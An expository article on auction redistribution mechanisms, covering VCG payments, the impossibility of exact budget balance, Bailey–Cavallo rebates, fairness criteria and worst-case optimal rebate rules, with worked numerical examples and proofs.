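# Returning auction payments to the bidders: redistribution mechanisms and budget balance

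## Why does a truthful auction leave money over?

A redistribution mechanism is a rule for sharing out something that a group owns in common. The members bid, the highest bidder gets the item, and as much of her payment as possible goes back to the members without giving anyone a reason to bid dishonestly. The subject belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics and computer science that studies rules for collective decisions among people who know their own preferences and may lie about them. Its foundations date from the 1970s, when economists focused mostly on public goods. Most of the work on returning auction payments came after 2000.

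In an ordinary auction, the seller receives the payment. Since the seller's welfare counts too, a high price only transfers money from one person to another. *Computationally Feasible Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design* (Guo, 2010) lists situations where this reasoning fails because there is no seller separate from the bidders. For example, partners who can no longer work together have to hand their company to one of them. Several parties discover an oil field in unclaimed territory and want it to go to whoever can make the best use of it. A group owns a powerful computer that only one member can use on a given day. *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (Cavallo, 2006) gives a more everyday example, in which housemates share a car and all want it on Friday night.

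An auction will find the member who values the company or the car most, but no one has a natural claim to the price she pays. If the money goes to an outsider, the group loses that amount and gets only honest bids in return. Money that leaves the group this way is usually called waste.

Returning the money to the bidders can distort their bids. Mishra and Sharma (2016), in *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms*, quote a newspaper's advice to quarrelling heirs to auction everything, pay the proceeds into the estate and divide them equally. An heir who expects a share of the price has a reason to push it up, so her bid no longer reflects what the item is worth to her.

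### The second-price auction

In the standard model, each participant has a private value for each possible outcome, which is an amount of money known only to her. Her utility is her value for the outcome minus what she pays. Because utilities are measured in money, they can be added up. Payments between participants cancel out in the sum, so only payments into or out of the group change the total.

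A mechanism takes everybody's reported values and returns a decision and a list of payments. It is strategy-proof if truthful reporting is best for each participant whatever the others report. It is efficient if the decision always maximises the total value, which for one item means that the item goes to the person who values it most. Efficiency here concerns only the allocation and ignores money lost in payments. It is enough to consider mechanisms in which people report their values and do best by telling the truth, because such mechanisms can reproduce whatever a more roundabout procedure achieves in equilibrium. This standard result is called the revelation principle.

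In Cavallo's example, four people want a single item and value it at 10, 8, 5 and 4. In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the first person gets the item, pays 8 and comes out 2 ahead. The other three get nothing and pay nothing. If there were a seller, total welfare would be 10, of which 8 would go to the seller. Without one, the group keeps 2 out of a possible 10. It would do better on average with a free lottery that gives each member a one-quarter chance of getting the item, for an expected total of 6.75.

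The price of 8 leaves bidders with no reason to bid anything other than their true values. For any bidder, let $p$ be the highest bid among the others. Her bid determines whether she wins, but if she wins she pays $p$ regardless of what she bid. She therefore wants to win if her value is above $p$ and lose if it is below, and bidding her value gives her the outcome she wants in either case.

In the example the first bidder faces $p = 8$. She gains 2 with any bid above 8 and nothing with any bid below it. The bidder with value 8 faces $p = 10$ and could win by bidding 11, but she would then pay 10 for something worth 8 to her. Neither of them needs to guess what the others will do. If the winner paid her own bid instead, the first bidder would want to bid just over 8, but she would have to guess the other bid, and if she guessed too low the item would go to someone who values it less. If the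 winner paid nothing, everyone would bid an enormous amount.

The second-highest bid also equals the value the other bidders lose because the winner takes part. Without the winner, the bidder with value 8 would have received the item, so the others lose exactly 8. The losers' participation doesn't deprive anyone of value, and they pay nothing.

### Groves mechanisms

This idea of making people pay for the effect they have on others extends to decisions of almost any kind. The general form carries the name of Theodore Groves, after Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*. Write $v_i(o)$ for participant $i$'s value for outcome $o$, $\hat v_i(o)$ for the value she reports, and $o^*$ for the outcome with the highest total reported value. A Groves mechanism implements $o^*$ and gives participant $i$ the transfer

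$$T_i \;=\; \sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(o^*) \;-\; C_i(\hat v_{-i}),$$

where $\hat v_{-i}$ stands for everybody's reports except hers. A negative transfer is a payment by her. The charge $C_i$ can be any function at all, provided that her own report does not enter it.

Her utility is then

$$v_i(o^*) + \sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(o^*) - C_i(\hat v_{-i}).$$

The first two terms add up to the total value of the decision, counting her true value and the others' reported values. If she reports truthfully, $o^*$ maximises this total, so lying can only lower it or leave it the same. Her report cannot change the charge $C_i$, so telling the truth is best for her. The argument assumes nothing else about $C_i$.

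If all the charges are zero, the winner in the example receives nothing beyond the item, while each of the three losers receives 10, the item's value to the winner. Everybody is truthful and ends up with 10, but whoever funds the scheme pays 30. Cavallo observes that such a mechanism would need a massive budget.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, sets each charge equal to the total value the others could have had without her:

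$$C_i(\hat v_{-i}) \;=\; \sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(o^*_{-i}),$$

with $o^*_{-i}$ the best outcome for the others alone. She therefore pays the difference between what the others could have had and what they do have. For one item this is the second-price auction:

| Bid | Others' value from the decision | VCG charge | Net transfer | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 | −8 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
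| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 30 | 38 | −8 | 2 |

The charges bring in 38, but 30 would have been enough to fund the transfers, so the remaining 8 leaves the group.

A mechanism runs no deficit if, for every set of reports, the participants' payments add up to at least zero, so it never needs outside money. It has exact budget balance if they always add up to exactly zero. In allocation problems, VCG meets the first condition but not the second, and the zero-charge version meets neither.

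Voluntary participation is a separate condition, which requires that each person end up no worse off than by staying out. VCG also meets this condition, since the winner never pays more than her bid and the losers pay nothing. This assumes that staying out is worth zero. Mishra and Sharma, who use the same benchmark, point out that it ignores property rights. A partner who already owns a quarter of the firm might reasonably expect more than zero for walking away, and a condition that accounted for her share would be harder to meet.

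### Why no other payment rule will do

Green and Laffont (1977) showed that when participants may have any valuations, the Groves mechanisms are the only ones that are both efficient and strategy-proof. In that setting, no payment rule outside the Groves family can waste less money while keeping both properties.

That left room for doubt, because real problems restrict valuations. In a one-item auction, everyone knows that a bidder gets no value from somebody else's winning, and with fewer possible lies to guard against, other mechanisms might work. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, removed most of that doubt by proving that the Groves form remains the only one on any smoothly connected domain. A domain, the set of valuations a participant might report, is smoothly connected if a differentiable path within it joins any two of them. Every convex domain qualifies,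 including a single value lying anywhere between zero and some maximum.

The one-item case shows why. The other bids are held fixed, and $p$ is again the highest of them. Efficiency requires that our bidder win when her value is above $p$ and lose when it is below. All the reports that make her win must cost her the same, or she would pick the cheapest, and likewise all the reports that make her lose. So she faces just two prices, one for winning and one for losing (the second may be negative). The gap between them has to be $p$. If it were $p+1$, a bidder with value $p+\tfrac12$ would underbid in order to lose. If it were $p-1$, a bidder with value $p-\tfrac12$ would overbid in order to win. The price of losing can still depend on the other bids in any way, and choosing it amounts to choosing the Groves charge.

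The argument fails without bidders whose values lie close to $p$, as Holmstrom's paper also shows with its own example. Suppose two housemates want the car, and each can value it only at 0 or 10. Whoever gets the car pays the other 5. If both report 10, the older one gets it, and if both report 0, it stays in the garage. If the other housemate reports 10, a housemate with value 10 ends up with 5 whether she gets the car or the money. If the other reports 0, she does better with the car than without it. A housemate with value 0 cannot gain by reporting 10. The rule is therefore efficient and strategy-proof, and all the money stays with the two housemates.

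Now suppose a value of 3 is also possible. Efficiency requires that a housemate with value 3 get the car when the other has no use for it, but at a price of 5 she would rather report 0. The scheme therefore depended on the gap between possible values. Most of the literature assumes there are no such gaps. Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces*, study domains that are not connected and note that earlier work had dealt only with connected ones.

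### Why the books cannot balance

On an ordinary domain, then, a designer who requires efficiency and strategy-proofness can choose only the charges. Could any choice of charges balance the budget?

Before any charges, a Groves mechanism for one item pays nothing to the winner and the winner's value to each of the other $n-1$ bidders. Exact balance therefore requires

$$C_1(v_{-1}) + C_2(v_{-2}) + \dots + C_n(v_{-n}) \;=\; (n-1)\,\max(v_1,\dots,v_n)$$

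for every possible set of values. Each function on the left omits one bid.

This is easy to manage for any single set of bids. If the bids are 10, 8, 5 and 4, the charges must add up to 30, and charges of 6, 8, 8 and 8 would do. But the first bidder's charge depends only on the other bids, 8, 5 and 4, so if it is 6 when she bids 10, it must also be 6 when she bids 3 or 1,000. The same applies to every other bidder's charge. The difficulty is finding charges that follow this rule and add up to the required total for every set of bids.

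Two bidders are enough to show that it cannot work. Let each value be 0 or 1. The equation then has to hold in four cases:

- values 0 and 0: $C_1(0)+C_2(0)=0$
- values 1 and 0: $C_1(0)+C_2(1)=1$
- values 0 and 1: $C_1(1)+C_2(0)=1$
- values 1 and 1: $C_1(1)+C_2(1)=1$

Add the two middle lines and the four charges sum to 2. Add the outer lines, and the same four charges sum to 1.

The same argument works for more bidders if we use signs. We give each of the $2^n$ profiles of zeros and ones a plus sign if it has an even number of ones and a minus sign if it has an odd number, then multiply the equation at each profile by its sign and add the results. To see what happens to $C_1$ on the left side, we pair the profiles that differ only in the first bidder's value. $C_1$ does not depend on that value, so it is the same for both profiles in a pair, and their opposite signs make the two terms cancel.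 The same holds for every other charge, so the left side is zero whatever the charge functions are.

The highest bid does not cancel. With four bidders the count runs as follows:

| Number of ones | Profiles | Sign | Highest bid | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | + | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | − | 1 | −4 |
| 2 | 6 | + | 1 | +6 |
| 3 | 4 | − | 1 | −4 |
| 4 | 1 | + | 1 | +1 |
| **Sum** | | | | **−1** |

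Multiplying by $n-1 = 3$ makes the right side −3, while the left side is 0. In general, the signed counts of all $2^n$ profiles sum to zero. The highest bid is 1 in every profile except the one with all zeros, so the signed sum of the highest bids omits that profile's +1 and equals −1. The right side is therefore $-(n-1)$, which is nonzero whenever there are two or more bidders.

The proof does not assume that the mechanism treats bidders alike, that it avoids deficits or that participation is voluntary, so dropping those requirements would not help. The specific values 0 and 1 don't matter either. With any low value $L$ and high value $H$, the right side becomes $-(n-1)(H-L)$, so even a group whose members all know that everyone's value lies between 9 and 10 cannot balance its budget exactly. The proof does need Holmstrom's theorem, which requires that the values between low and high also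 be possible. The housemates with values of 0 or 10 can balance their budget because their rule is not a Groves mechanism.

The same sum gives a lower bound on the waste. Suppose there are four bidders with values of 0 or 10, and the mechanism never runs a deficit, so waste is never negative. The waste at each profile is the total of the charges minus three times the highest bid, and its signed sum is +30. The eight profiles with a plus sign must therefore waste at least 30 in total, so at least one of them wastes 3.75 or more. With ten bidders, that figure falls to about 0.18. There may be no rule that attains this bound, but it suggests that the impossibility matters most in small groups.

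### Whose result it is, and how far it reaches

Researchers credit the impossibility result to different people. Cavallo traces it to Hurwicz (1975), while Mishra and Sharma trace it to Green and Laffont (1979). Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, cite Green and Laffont, Hurwicz, and Walker for three different proofs.

The argument with zeros and ones is closest in spirit to Walker's. The profiles are the corners of a cube, and Mishra and Sharma liken a condition of their own to what they call Walker's "cubical array lemma". Their condition applies to any rule for allocating one item, efficient or not, that treats equal bidders equally. It uses the payments the rule collects when a bidder with value zero pays nothing. It adds up the revenues that result from replacing each possible subset of the bids with zeros, with a plus sign for subsets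 of even size and a minus sign for odd. Exact balance is possible only if this sum is zero for every set of positive values. For the second-price auction on 10, 8, 5 and 4, the revenue is 8 with all the bids in place. The four cases with one bid replaced bring in 26 in total, and the six cases with two replaced bring in 30. With three or more replaced, there is no revenue. The sum is $8 - 26 + 30 = 12$, so exact balance is impossible for this auction.

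Walker's *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism* (1980) shows that, in the class of problems it treats, any strategy-proof mechanism misses the optimum in virtually every case. Hurwicz and Walker's *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* (1990) extends this result to economies in which people only trade goods, for mechanisms whose outcome varies continuously with the reports.

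I would not carry "virtually everywhere" over to a single indivisible item, where the outcome jumps from one person to another.

If the group chooses one member in advance to sit out, auctions the item among the others and gives her the winner's payment, the result is efficient and budget-balanced unless she values the item most.

Exact balance is sometimes possible outside auctions. Laffont and Maskin study a group choosing the quantity $K$ of a public good, where a single number $\theta_i$ describes each member's tastes. Instead of taking the alternating sum, they differentiate once with respect to each member's number, which gives zero for any function that omits one of those numbers. When every member's valuation has the form $\theta_i K - K^2/2$, the best attainable total is $(\theta_1+\dots+\theta_n)^2/2n$. Differentiating this quadratic with respect to three different members' numbers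 gives zero, so suitable charges balance the budget for any group of three or more. For valuations of the form $K-\theta_i K^2$, the derivative does not vanish and balance is impossible. Laffont and Maskin conjectured that the quadratic family is the only nontrivial one that allows exact balance.

For a single item, no truthful and efficient mechanism can always balance the budget exactly, so the practical aim is to waste as little money as possible. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) credits the Green–Laffont impossibility with starting the search for efficient mechanisms that come closest to balance. Since only the charges can be chosen, that search amounts to lowering each bidder's VCG charge by an amount that bidder cannot influence. Such a reduction is a rebate, and *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) states that every Groves mechanism that runs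 no deficit is VCG followed by rebates. With bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the winner's VCG payment is 8, so at most 8 can be returned as rebates.

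## How can the money go back without changing the bids?

The obvious way to return the 8, an equal split that gives each of the four bidders 2, gives the losing bidders a reason to overbid. If the bidder who values the item at 8 bids 9, she still loses, but the price rises to 9 and her share to 2.25. Overbidding is risky, because with a bid of 11 she would win an item worth 8 to her at a price of 10, and with 2.50 back she would end up with 0.50 instead of 2. Her best bid is just under the highest one, so she has to guess what that is, which the second-price auction was meant to make unnecessary. The bidders with values 5 and 4 could try the same thing. Porter, Shoham and Tennenholtz already treated this problem as well known in *Fair imposition* (2004).

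Leaving some bidders out of the split doesn't help. Suppose the money goes only to the people who neither won nor set the price, so the bidders with values 5 and 4 split the price of 8 and get 4 each. The bidder with value 8 gets nothing if she bids her true value. If she bids 4.90 instead, she drops to third place, the price falls to 5, and she gets half of it, 2.50.

### Ignoring the recipient's own bid

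Both schemes fail because a bidder can change her own rebate by changing her bid. Calculating each bidder's rebate, $r_i(\hat v_{-i})$, from the other bidders' bids alone fixes this. Like the Groves charge, the rebate then gives her no reason to misreport her value.

Basing each person's rebate only on the other people's bids is also the only way to return the money without changing the bids on the domains that Holmstrom's theorem covers, because the rebate there has to be part of the Groves charge, as Cavallo points out. Gujar and Narahari (2014), in *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects*, state the condition as an "if and only if" for rules that treat everyone alike, where the same function computes every person's rebate from the others' bids. Computer searches for better rebates start from the same condition, as in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design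 Framework with Large Language Models* (2025).

The designer has to set a bidder's rebate without using her bid, and the auction's revenue has to cover it whatever she bids. The bidder with value 8 faces bids of 10, 5 and 4. If she bids 5 or less, the price is 5. If she bids between 5 and 10, the price is her own bid, and above 10 it is 10. So the auction always brings in at least 5, the second-highest of the other bids. The four bidders have to share this money, so her rebate is a quarter of 5, or 1.25.

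With one item and $n$ bidders, the Bailey–Cavallo rule pays each bidder $1/n$ of the second-highest bid among the others.

| Bid | Other bids | Second-highest of these | Rebate | Utility under VCG | Utility with rebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8, 5, 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 2 | 3.25 |
| 8 | 10, 5, 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 10, 8, 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 10, 8, 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **6.50** | **2** | **8.50** |

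The group gets back 6.50 of the 8, or 81 per cent. Its total utility rises from 2 to 8.50, which is more than the 6.75 it could expect from a free lottery. If the bidder with value 8 now bids 9, the price goes up, but the extra rebates go to the two lowest bidders and her rebate stays at 1.25.

### How much is lost

Let the bids in descending order be $b_1, b_2, b_3$ and so on. For each of the top two bidders, the second-highest of the other bids is $b_3$. For each of the remaining $n-2$ bidders it is $b_2$. The waste is therefore

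$$b_2 - \left(\frac{2}{n}\,b_3 + \frac{n-2}{n}\,b_2\right) \;=\; \frac{2}{n}\,(b_2-b_3).$$

This is never negative, so the rule never runs a deficit. In the example, the amount left over is $\tfrac{2}{4}(8-5) = 1.50$. If the third bid had been 8 instead of 5, all the money would have gone back. With two bidders, none of the money goes back, because either bidder could bring the price down to zero by bidding zero.

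If no value can exceed some maximum $M$, the waste is at most $2M/n$, so it approaches zero as the number of bidders $n$ grows. With a maximum of 10 and a hundred bidders, it cannot exceed 0.20. Cavallo expects the second and third bids to move closer together as more people bid, which would reduce the waste further, but the $2M/n$ bound holds even if they don't. Without rebates, VCG wastes the entire second-highest bid, regardless of the number of bidders.

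The earlier argument with signed sums shows that, with four bidders whose values are 0 or 10, any no-deficit rule must waste a total of at least 30 across the eight profiles with an even number of tens. The Bailey–Cavallo rule wastes exactly 30, with 5 in each of the six profiles with two tens and nothing in any other profile. Another no-deficit rule could lower the largest loss only by spreading the waste over more of the eight profiles.

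Cavallo shows that the winner can pay the rebates directly and publicly destroy the leftover 1.50, so the group does not need an outsider to take it. This works provided that everybody announces their bids at the same time and no single member can block the result. It guarantees only that nobody gains by departing from the procedure as long as the others follow it, which is weaker than strategy-proofness.

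### Where the rule came from

Researchers reached this rule from several directions. Gujar and Narahari credit Laffont (1979) with first proposing to return the surplus without spoiling the incentives. The reference list of their earlier paper, *On Optimal Linear Redistribution of VCG Payments in Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2008), points to a chapter Laffont wrote with Maskin, *A differentiable approach to expected utility maximizing mechanisms* (1979). The chapter deals with participants who maximise expected utility, as its title indicates and Laffont and Maskin confirm in their 1980 paper, so truth-telling has to be best only on average, given what a person believes about the others. The chapter is therefore a forerunner in its aim, but it uses a weaker standard of truthfulness than the later rules.

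*The demand revealing process* (Bailey, 1997) takes its title from the name for VCG in public finance, where the participants are taxpayers. Bailey set out to refute the "established, frequently repeated proposition" that the surplus could not go back to taxpayers without disturbing their incentives. He applied the idea behind VCG a second time. VCG charges each person based on what the others could have had without her, and Bailey refunds her $1/n$ of what the mechanism would have collected without her. The refunds do not add up exactly to the surplus, but Bailey describes the discrepancy as random with a mean of zero and finds that it vanishes as the economy grows.

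Porter and colleagues started from a different problem, in which an authority has to impose an unwelcome task on one of several parties. Each party knows only her own cost, and the authority wants to assign the task fairly and without paying for it. They were motivated by the US military, which relies on civilian airlines for much of its transport. An earlier version of their work is Shoham and Tennenholtz (2001), *Fair Imposition*. Porter and colleagues' mechanism is the rule in the table above with costs in place of values, and *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* describes it as an independent discovery.

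*Handling Self-Interest in Groups, with Minimal Cost* (Cavallo, 2006) extended the idea to group decisions in general. The belief that Bailey had attacked nine years earlier was evidently still around, since Cavallo writes that people often describe the VCG payments as necessary for an efficient, truthful mechanism without a deficit, and that this is "in fact not generally true". In *Fairness and Welfare Through Redistribution When Utility is Transferable*, Cavallo (2012) named Bailey as the first, to his knowledge, to derive a redistribution mechanism.

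### Removing the bidder or varying her bid

Bailey's rule and Cavallo's rule are not quite the same. Bailey takes the revenue that VCG would raise if the bidder were absent. Cavallo takes the lowest revenue that VCG could raise given any report she might make. If $T$ is the total of the VCG payments, Cavallo's amount is

$$S_i(\hat v_{-i}) \;=\; \min_{v_i'}\; T(v_i', \hat v_{-i}),$$

and he calls it the surplus guarantee. Each person receives $S_i/n$.

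When a single item is sold and bids can be as low as zero, the two calculations agree. Staying away has the same effect on the price as bidding zero, and bidding more never lowers the price. More generally, Guo notes that the rules coincide when revenue is monotonic, meaning that an additional bidder never lowers it.

That condition can fail when there are several items. Suppose one bidder wants items A and B together and values the pair at 10, a second wants only A and a third wants only B, each at 12. The second and third bidders win and pay nothing, because the first would lose even if one of them left. If the third bidder were absent, though, the second would have to outbid the first and would pay 10, and likewise for the third if the second were absent. Under Bailey's rule, the second and third bidders would each receive a third of 10 although the auction has raised no money, leaving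 a deficit of 6.67. Under Cavallo's rule, nobody would receive anything.

Cavallo's rule can never run a deficit, and the proof in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* takes one line. The actual revenue $T$ is at least as large as every $S_i$, since $S_i$ is a minimum over reports that include the one she really made. What remains after the rebates is

$$T-\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{S_i}{n} \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{T-S_i}{n} \;\ge\; 0.$$

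With bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the guarantees are 5, 5, 8 and 8, so the remainder is $(3+3+0+0)/4 = 1.50$, as before.

Cavallo's rule sometimes returns more than Bailey's. Suppose there are two bidders and everyone knows that both values are at least 3. With one bidder removed there is no revenue, so Bailey's rule returns nothing. But neither bidder can claim a value below 3, so the price is always at least 3, and Cavallo's rule returns 1.50 to each.

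Dividing by $n$ treats everyone alike, but the group could also safely name one member in advance and give that member her whole guarantee. If it named the bidder with value 5, she would receive the whole payment of 8. If it named the bidder with value 10 or 8, only 5 would go back. Choosing the member by a fair draw returns 6.50 on average, the same as equal division, but makes the result depend on luck. Because such a draw sometimes returns more, Cavallo claimed only that his rule was the best among those that treat people alike. Even that claim was too strong. Guo reports that with ten bidders, a later rule always returns over 98 per cent of the payments, while Cavallo's can return as little as 80 per cent.

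### When no rebate is possible

The surplus guarantee $S_i$ is also an upper bound on bidder $i$'s rebate in any efficient, strategy-proof mechanism with voluntary participation and no deficit. If her rebate were larger, it would exceed all the money available for some report she could make. When $S_i$ is zero, she can receive nothing, and Cavallo shows that this happens to every bidder if valuations are completely unrestricted.

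To see why, suppose the four people in the example may also care about who else gets the item. The person with value 4 could then report that she places no value on having it herself but values the first person's having it at 10. Giving the first person the item would then be worth a total of 20. It would still be worth at least 10 without any one person's report, while the next-best outcome is worth 8. No single report would change the decision, so VCG would charge nobody. Since she could make this report, the revenue guaranteed regardless of what she says is zero.

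Cavallo calls this ability the "potential for universal relevance nullification". Anyone with an unrestricted valuation has it. She can find the outcome that is best for the others, report a value for it as large as any value they reported, and report zero for everything else. The decision then stays the same no matter whose report is left out. A bidder in an ordinary single-item auction can't do this, because everyone knows that she gains nothing when somebody else wins. She can only compete for the item or stay out of the way, and neither removes the competition among the others. Rebates therefore depend on knowing something about people's preferences in advance. Even with one item, that knowledge is missing if a bidder might be glad to see a friend win.

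Auctions of several goods usually come with some such knowledge. A person with no goods gets no value, an extra good never makes her worse off, and she doesn't care what the others receive. Cavallo illustrates his general rule with three people and two goods:

| Person | Value of A alone | Value of B alone | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 11 |

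The best allocation gives A to person 3 and B to person 2, for a total value of 13. VCG charges 5 to person 2 and 6 to person 3, so 11 leaves the group and total utility is 2. Cavallo reports guarantees of 8, 11 and 10 for the three people. Each person gets back a third of their guarantee. These refunds total 9.67, or 88 per cent of the payments, and raise total utility to 11.67.

These three guarantees are the revenues with each person removed, which is Bailey's calculation. Two of them are too high under Cavallo's definition. If person 2 raised her bid for B from 6 to 8, she would still pay 5, but person 3 would pay 4 instead of 6, and revenue would fall to 9. Person 3 could also bring it down to 9 by bidding 8 for B. The lowest revenues that each person's bids could produce are therefore 8, 9 and 9, and the rule returns 8.67, or 79 per cent of the revenue. The two rules are easy to confuse,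 but only Cavallo's guarantees that there will be no deficit in a case like this.

Cavallo also ran simulations to see how the rebates depend on the structure of preferences. Each simulated problem had exactly one outcome belonging to each person. He drew a maximum value for each person at random between 0 and 100, and then a value for her own outcome between 0 and that maximum. Her values for the other outcomes lay between 0 and $1-e$ times her maximum. At $e=1$ people care only about their own outcome, as in a single-item auction, and at $e=0$ they may care about all outcomes equally. He generated 100 problems for each of 21 values of $e$, with groups of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 20 people.

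The share of the money returned hardly changed as $e$ went from 0 to 0.5, then rose roughly linearly up to $e=1$. So a mild tendency to prefer one's own outcome doesn't help much, and the large rebates of the single-item auction require preferences that are close to exclusive. Larger groups recovered a larger share. The values were all independent random draws, so we can't tell from the simulations where real disputes lie on this scale. Finding the guarantee means searching over all the reports a person could make, but this proved practical, taking 24 seconds per person on an ordinary computer of the time with 100 people and 100 outcomes.

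### Are the rebates fair?

With bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the runner-up, who values the item at 8, gets 1.25, while those who value it less get 2. She ends up with the least of anyone. Porter and colleagues noticed the same effect in their setting, where the party with the second-lowest cost pays more than the parties with higher costs, and called it a competence penalty.

Their main test of fairness concerns the worst-off participant. In an auction, a mechanism is $k$-fair if everyone's utility is at least $1/n$ of the $k$-th highest value. In the example, 1-fairness would guarantee everyone 2.50, 2-fairness would guarantee 2 and 3-fairness 1.25. The Bailey–Cavallo rule is 3-fair, and the runner-up gets exactly the guaranteed minimum. Atlamaz and Yengin (2008), in *Fair groves mechanisms*, relate these standards to the philosopher John Rawls's maximin criterion, which judges an arrangement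 by how its worst-off member fares.

The example shows why no efficient, strategy-proof mechanism without a deficit can be 2-fair. A loser's rebate cannot depend on her bid, so it has to be large enough even if she bids just under 10. The second-highest bid would then be almost 10 and her fair minimum 2.50. Each of the three losers must therefore receive 2.50, or 7.50 in total. The winner's net payment also has to be the same for every winning bid, including one just above 8. With a value that low, she could pay no more than 6 and still keep her minimum of 2. The mechanism would therefore run a deficit, because it would collect at most 6 and pay out 7.50.

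Porter and colleagues show that 1-fairness is possible if someone covers a limited deficit. Each person receives $1/n$ of the highest bid among the others, instead of $1/n$ of the second-highest. In the example, the winner gets back 2 and each loser gets 2.50, for a total of 9.50. The winner's payment covers 8 of this, and an outsider has to add the other 1.50. The deficit never exceeds the gap between the two best bids. If the two cheapest airlines could provide a flight for \$750,000 and \$800,000, the government would have to cover a deficit of at most \$50,000. The competence penalty also disappears, because all the losers receive the same amount.

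Without outside money, the penalty is unavoidable for any efficient, strategy-proof mechanism that guarantees everyone even $1/n$ of the lowest value. The proof shows that if no loser may receive less than someone who bid lower, each loser must receive at least $1/n$ of the bid just above hers. With four bidders, the runner-up would then be owed a quarter of the winning bid. If the winner bid 1,000, the runner-up would be owed 250, but the auction would still bring in only 8. Porter and colleagues recommend their rule for auctions whose bidders all have an equal prior claim, such as siblings in a probate court, partly because people with no use for the item would otherwise join just to collect the rebate.

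Cavallo's *Fairness and Welfare in Division of Goods When Utility is Transferable* later replaced such yes-or-no tests with measures of degree. A person's envy is the share of utility she loses by having her own outcome and payment instead of her favorite among all the participants'. Her disproportionality is how far her utility falls short of $1/n$ of what it would be if she got the item for free. Both measures range from 0 to 1, and Cavallo averages each over the group.

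In the example, the runner-up gets 1.25 and would rather have the 2 that each lower bidder gets, so her envy is 0.375. A quarter of her value is also 2, so her disproportionality is 0.375 too. Both measures are zero for everyone else, and both averages are about 0.09. Under plain VCG, nobody envies anybody because the losers all get nothing and none of them would want the item at a price of 8. But all four people get less than a quarter of their value, and the average disproportionality is 0.80. Cavallo proves that in every single-item problem, the Bailey–Cavallo rule leaves at least $n-2$ people with zero envy and zero disproportionality.

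He also estimated the averages for random values between 0 and 1:

| Bidders | Envy, VCG | Envy, Bailey–Cavallo | Disproportionality, VCG | Disproportionality, Bailey–Cavallo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.764 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.867 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.935 | 0.012 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.957 | 0.005 |

The rebates introduce a little envy but remove most of the disproportionality. With ten bidders, the rule that returns more in the worst case creates about three times as much envy, an average of 0.037.

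The figures for large groups make the rule look somewhat better than it is, because they average over fifteen people a loss that falls on one or two of them. A runner-up compares her rebate of $b_3/n$ with the $b_2/n$ that lower bidders receive, and their ratio does not depend on the size of the group. If the second and third bids are 8 and 5 dollars, she gets 37.5 per cent less than they do, whether there are four bidders or four hundred. With four hundred, however, the difference is less than one cent on an item she values at 8 dollars.

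## How much can be returned in the worst case?

If the bids in the example had been 10, 8, 0 and 0, the Bailey–Cavallo rule would have returned only 4 of the 8 paid. In general, it can lose up to $2/n$ of the payment. In *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, Guo and Conitzer (2009) looked for the rule that does best in the worst case, a problem they first studied in a 2007 conference paper. The proofs are in Guo's thesis.

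Their setting is slightly more general than a single-item auction. A group has $m$ identical units to share among $n$ bidders, where $m < n$ and each bidder wants at most one unit (unit demand). VCG gives the units to the $m$ highest bidders and charges each of them the highest losing bid, $b_{m+1}$, so it collects $m\,b_{m+1}$. With two units and the usual four bids, the bidders with values 10 and 8 win and pay 5 each.

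A rule guarantees a share $k$ if it returns at least $k$ times the total payments whatever people bid. It must never return more than the total payments, and it must leave no bidder worse off than if they had stayed out. The aim is to make $k$ as large as possible.

### Rebates that use all the other bids

The Bailey–Cavallo rule bases each rebate on just one of the other bids. Guo and Conitzer let it depend on all of them. If the other bids in descending order are $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{n-1}$, the rebate is

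$$r = c_0 + c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \dots + c_{n-1}x_{n-1},$$

with the same constants for everybody. Choosing a rule then means choosing $n$ numbers.

The constants $c_0$ to $c_m$ must be zero, because if no more than $m$ people bid more than zero, the units are free and there is nothing to return. For a single item, the rebate can therefore depend only on the second-highest of the other bids and those below it. The Bailey–Cavallo rule sets $c_{m+1} = m/n$ and every other constant to zero.

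Another simple rule, given by Guo for one item, pays each bidder $\frac{1}{n-2}$ of the second-highest other bid minus $\frac{2}{(n-2)(n-3)}$ of the third-highest. In total, it returns the whole auction payment except for $\frac{6}{(n-2)(n-3)}$ of the fourth-highest bid. With six bidders, this rule can lose half the payment, while the Bailey–Cavallo rule never loses more than a third. With twelve, it loses at most a fifteenth, while Bailey–Cavallo can lose a sixth. Which of the two is better depends on the number of bidders, and there are infinitely many other possible lists of constants.

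### Reducing the problem to bids of 0 and 1

A guarantee has to hold for every possible set of bids, which gives infinitely many conditions, but linearity reduces them to a few. For example, the bids 10, 8, 5 and 4 can be split into layers: all four people bid at least 4, the top three bid 1 more, the top two another 3, and the top bidder another 2. Within each layer, some people bid the same amount and the rest bid nothing. The price and the rebates are fixed multiples of the ordered bids, so the totals for the original bids are the sums of the totals for the layers. A rule that meets its guarantee whenever each person bids either 0 or 1 therefore meets it for all bids.

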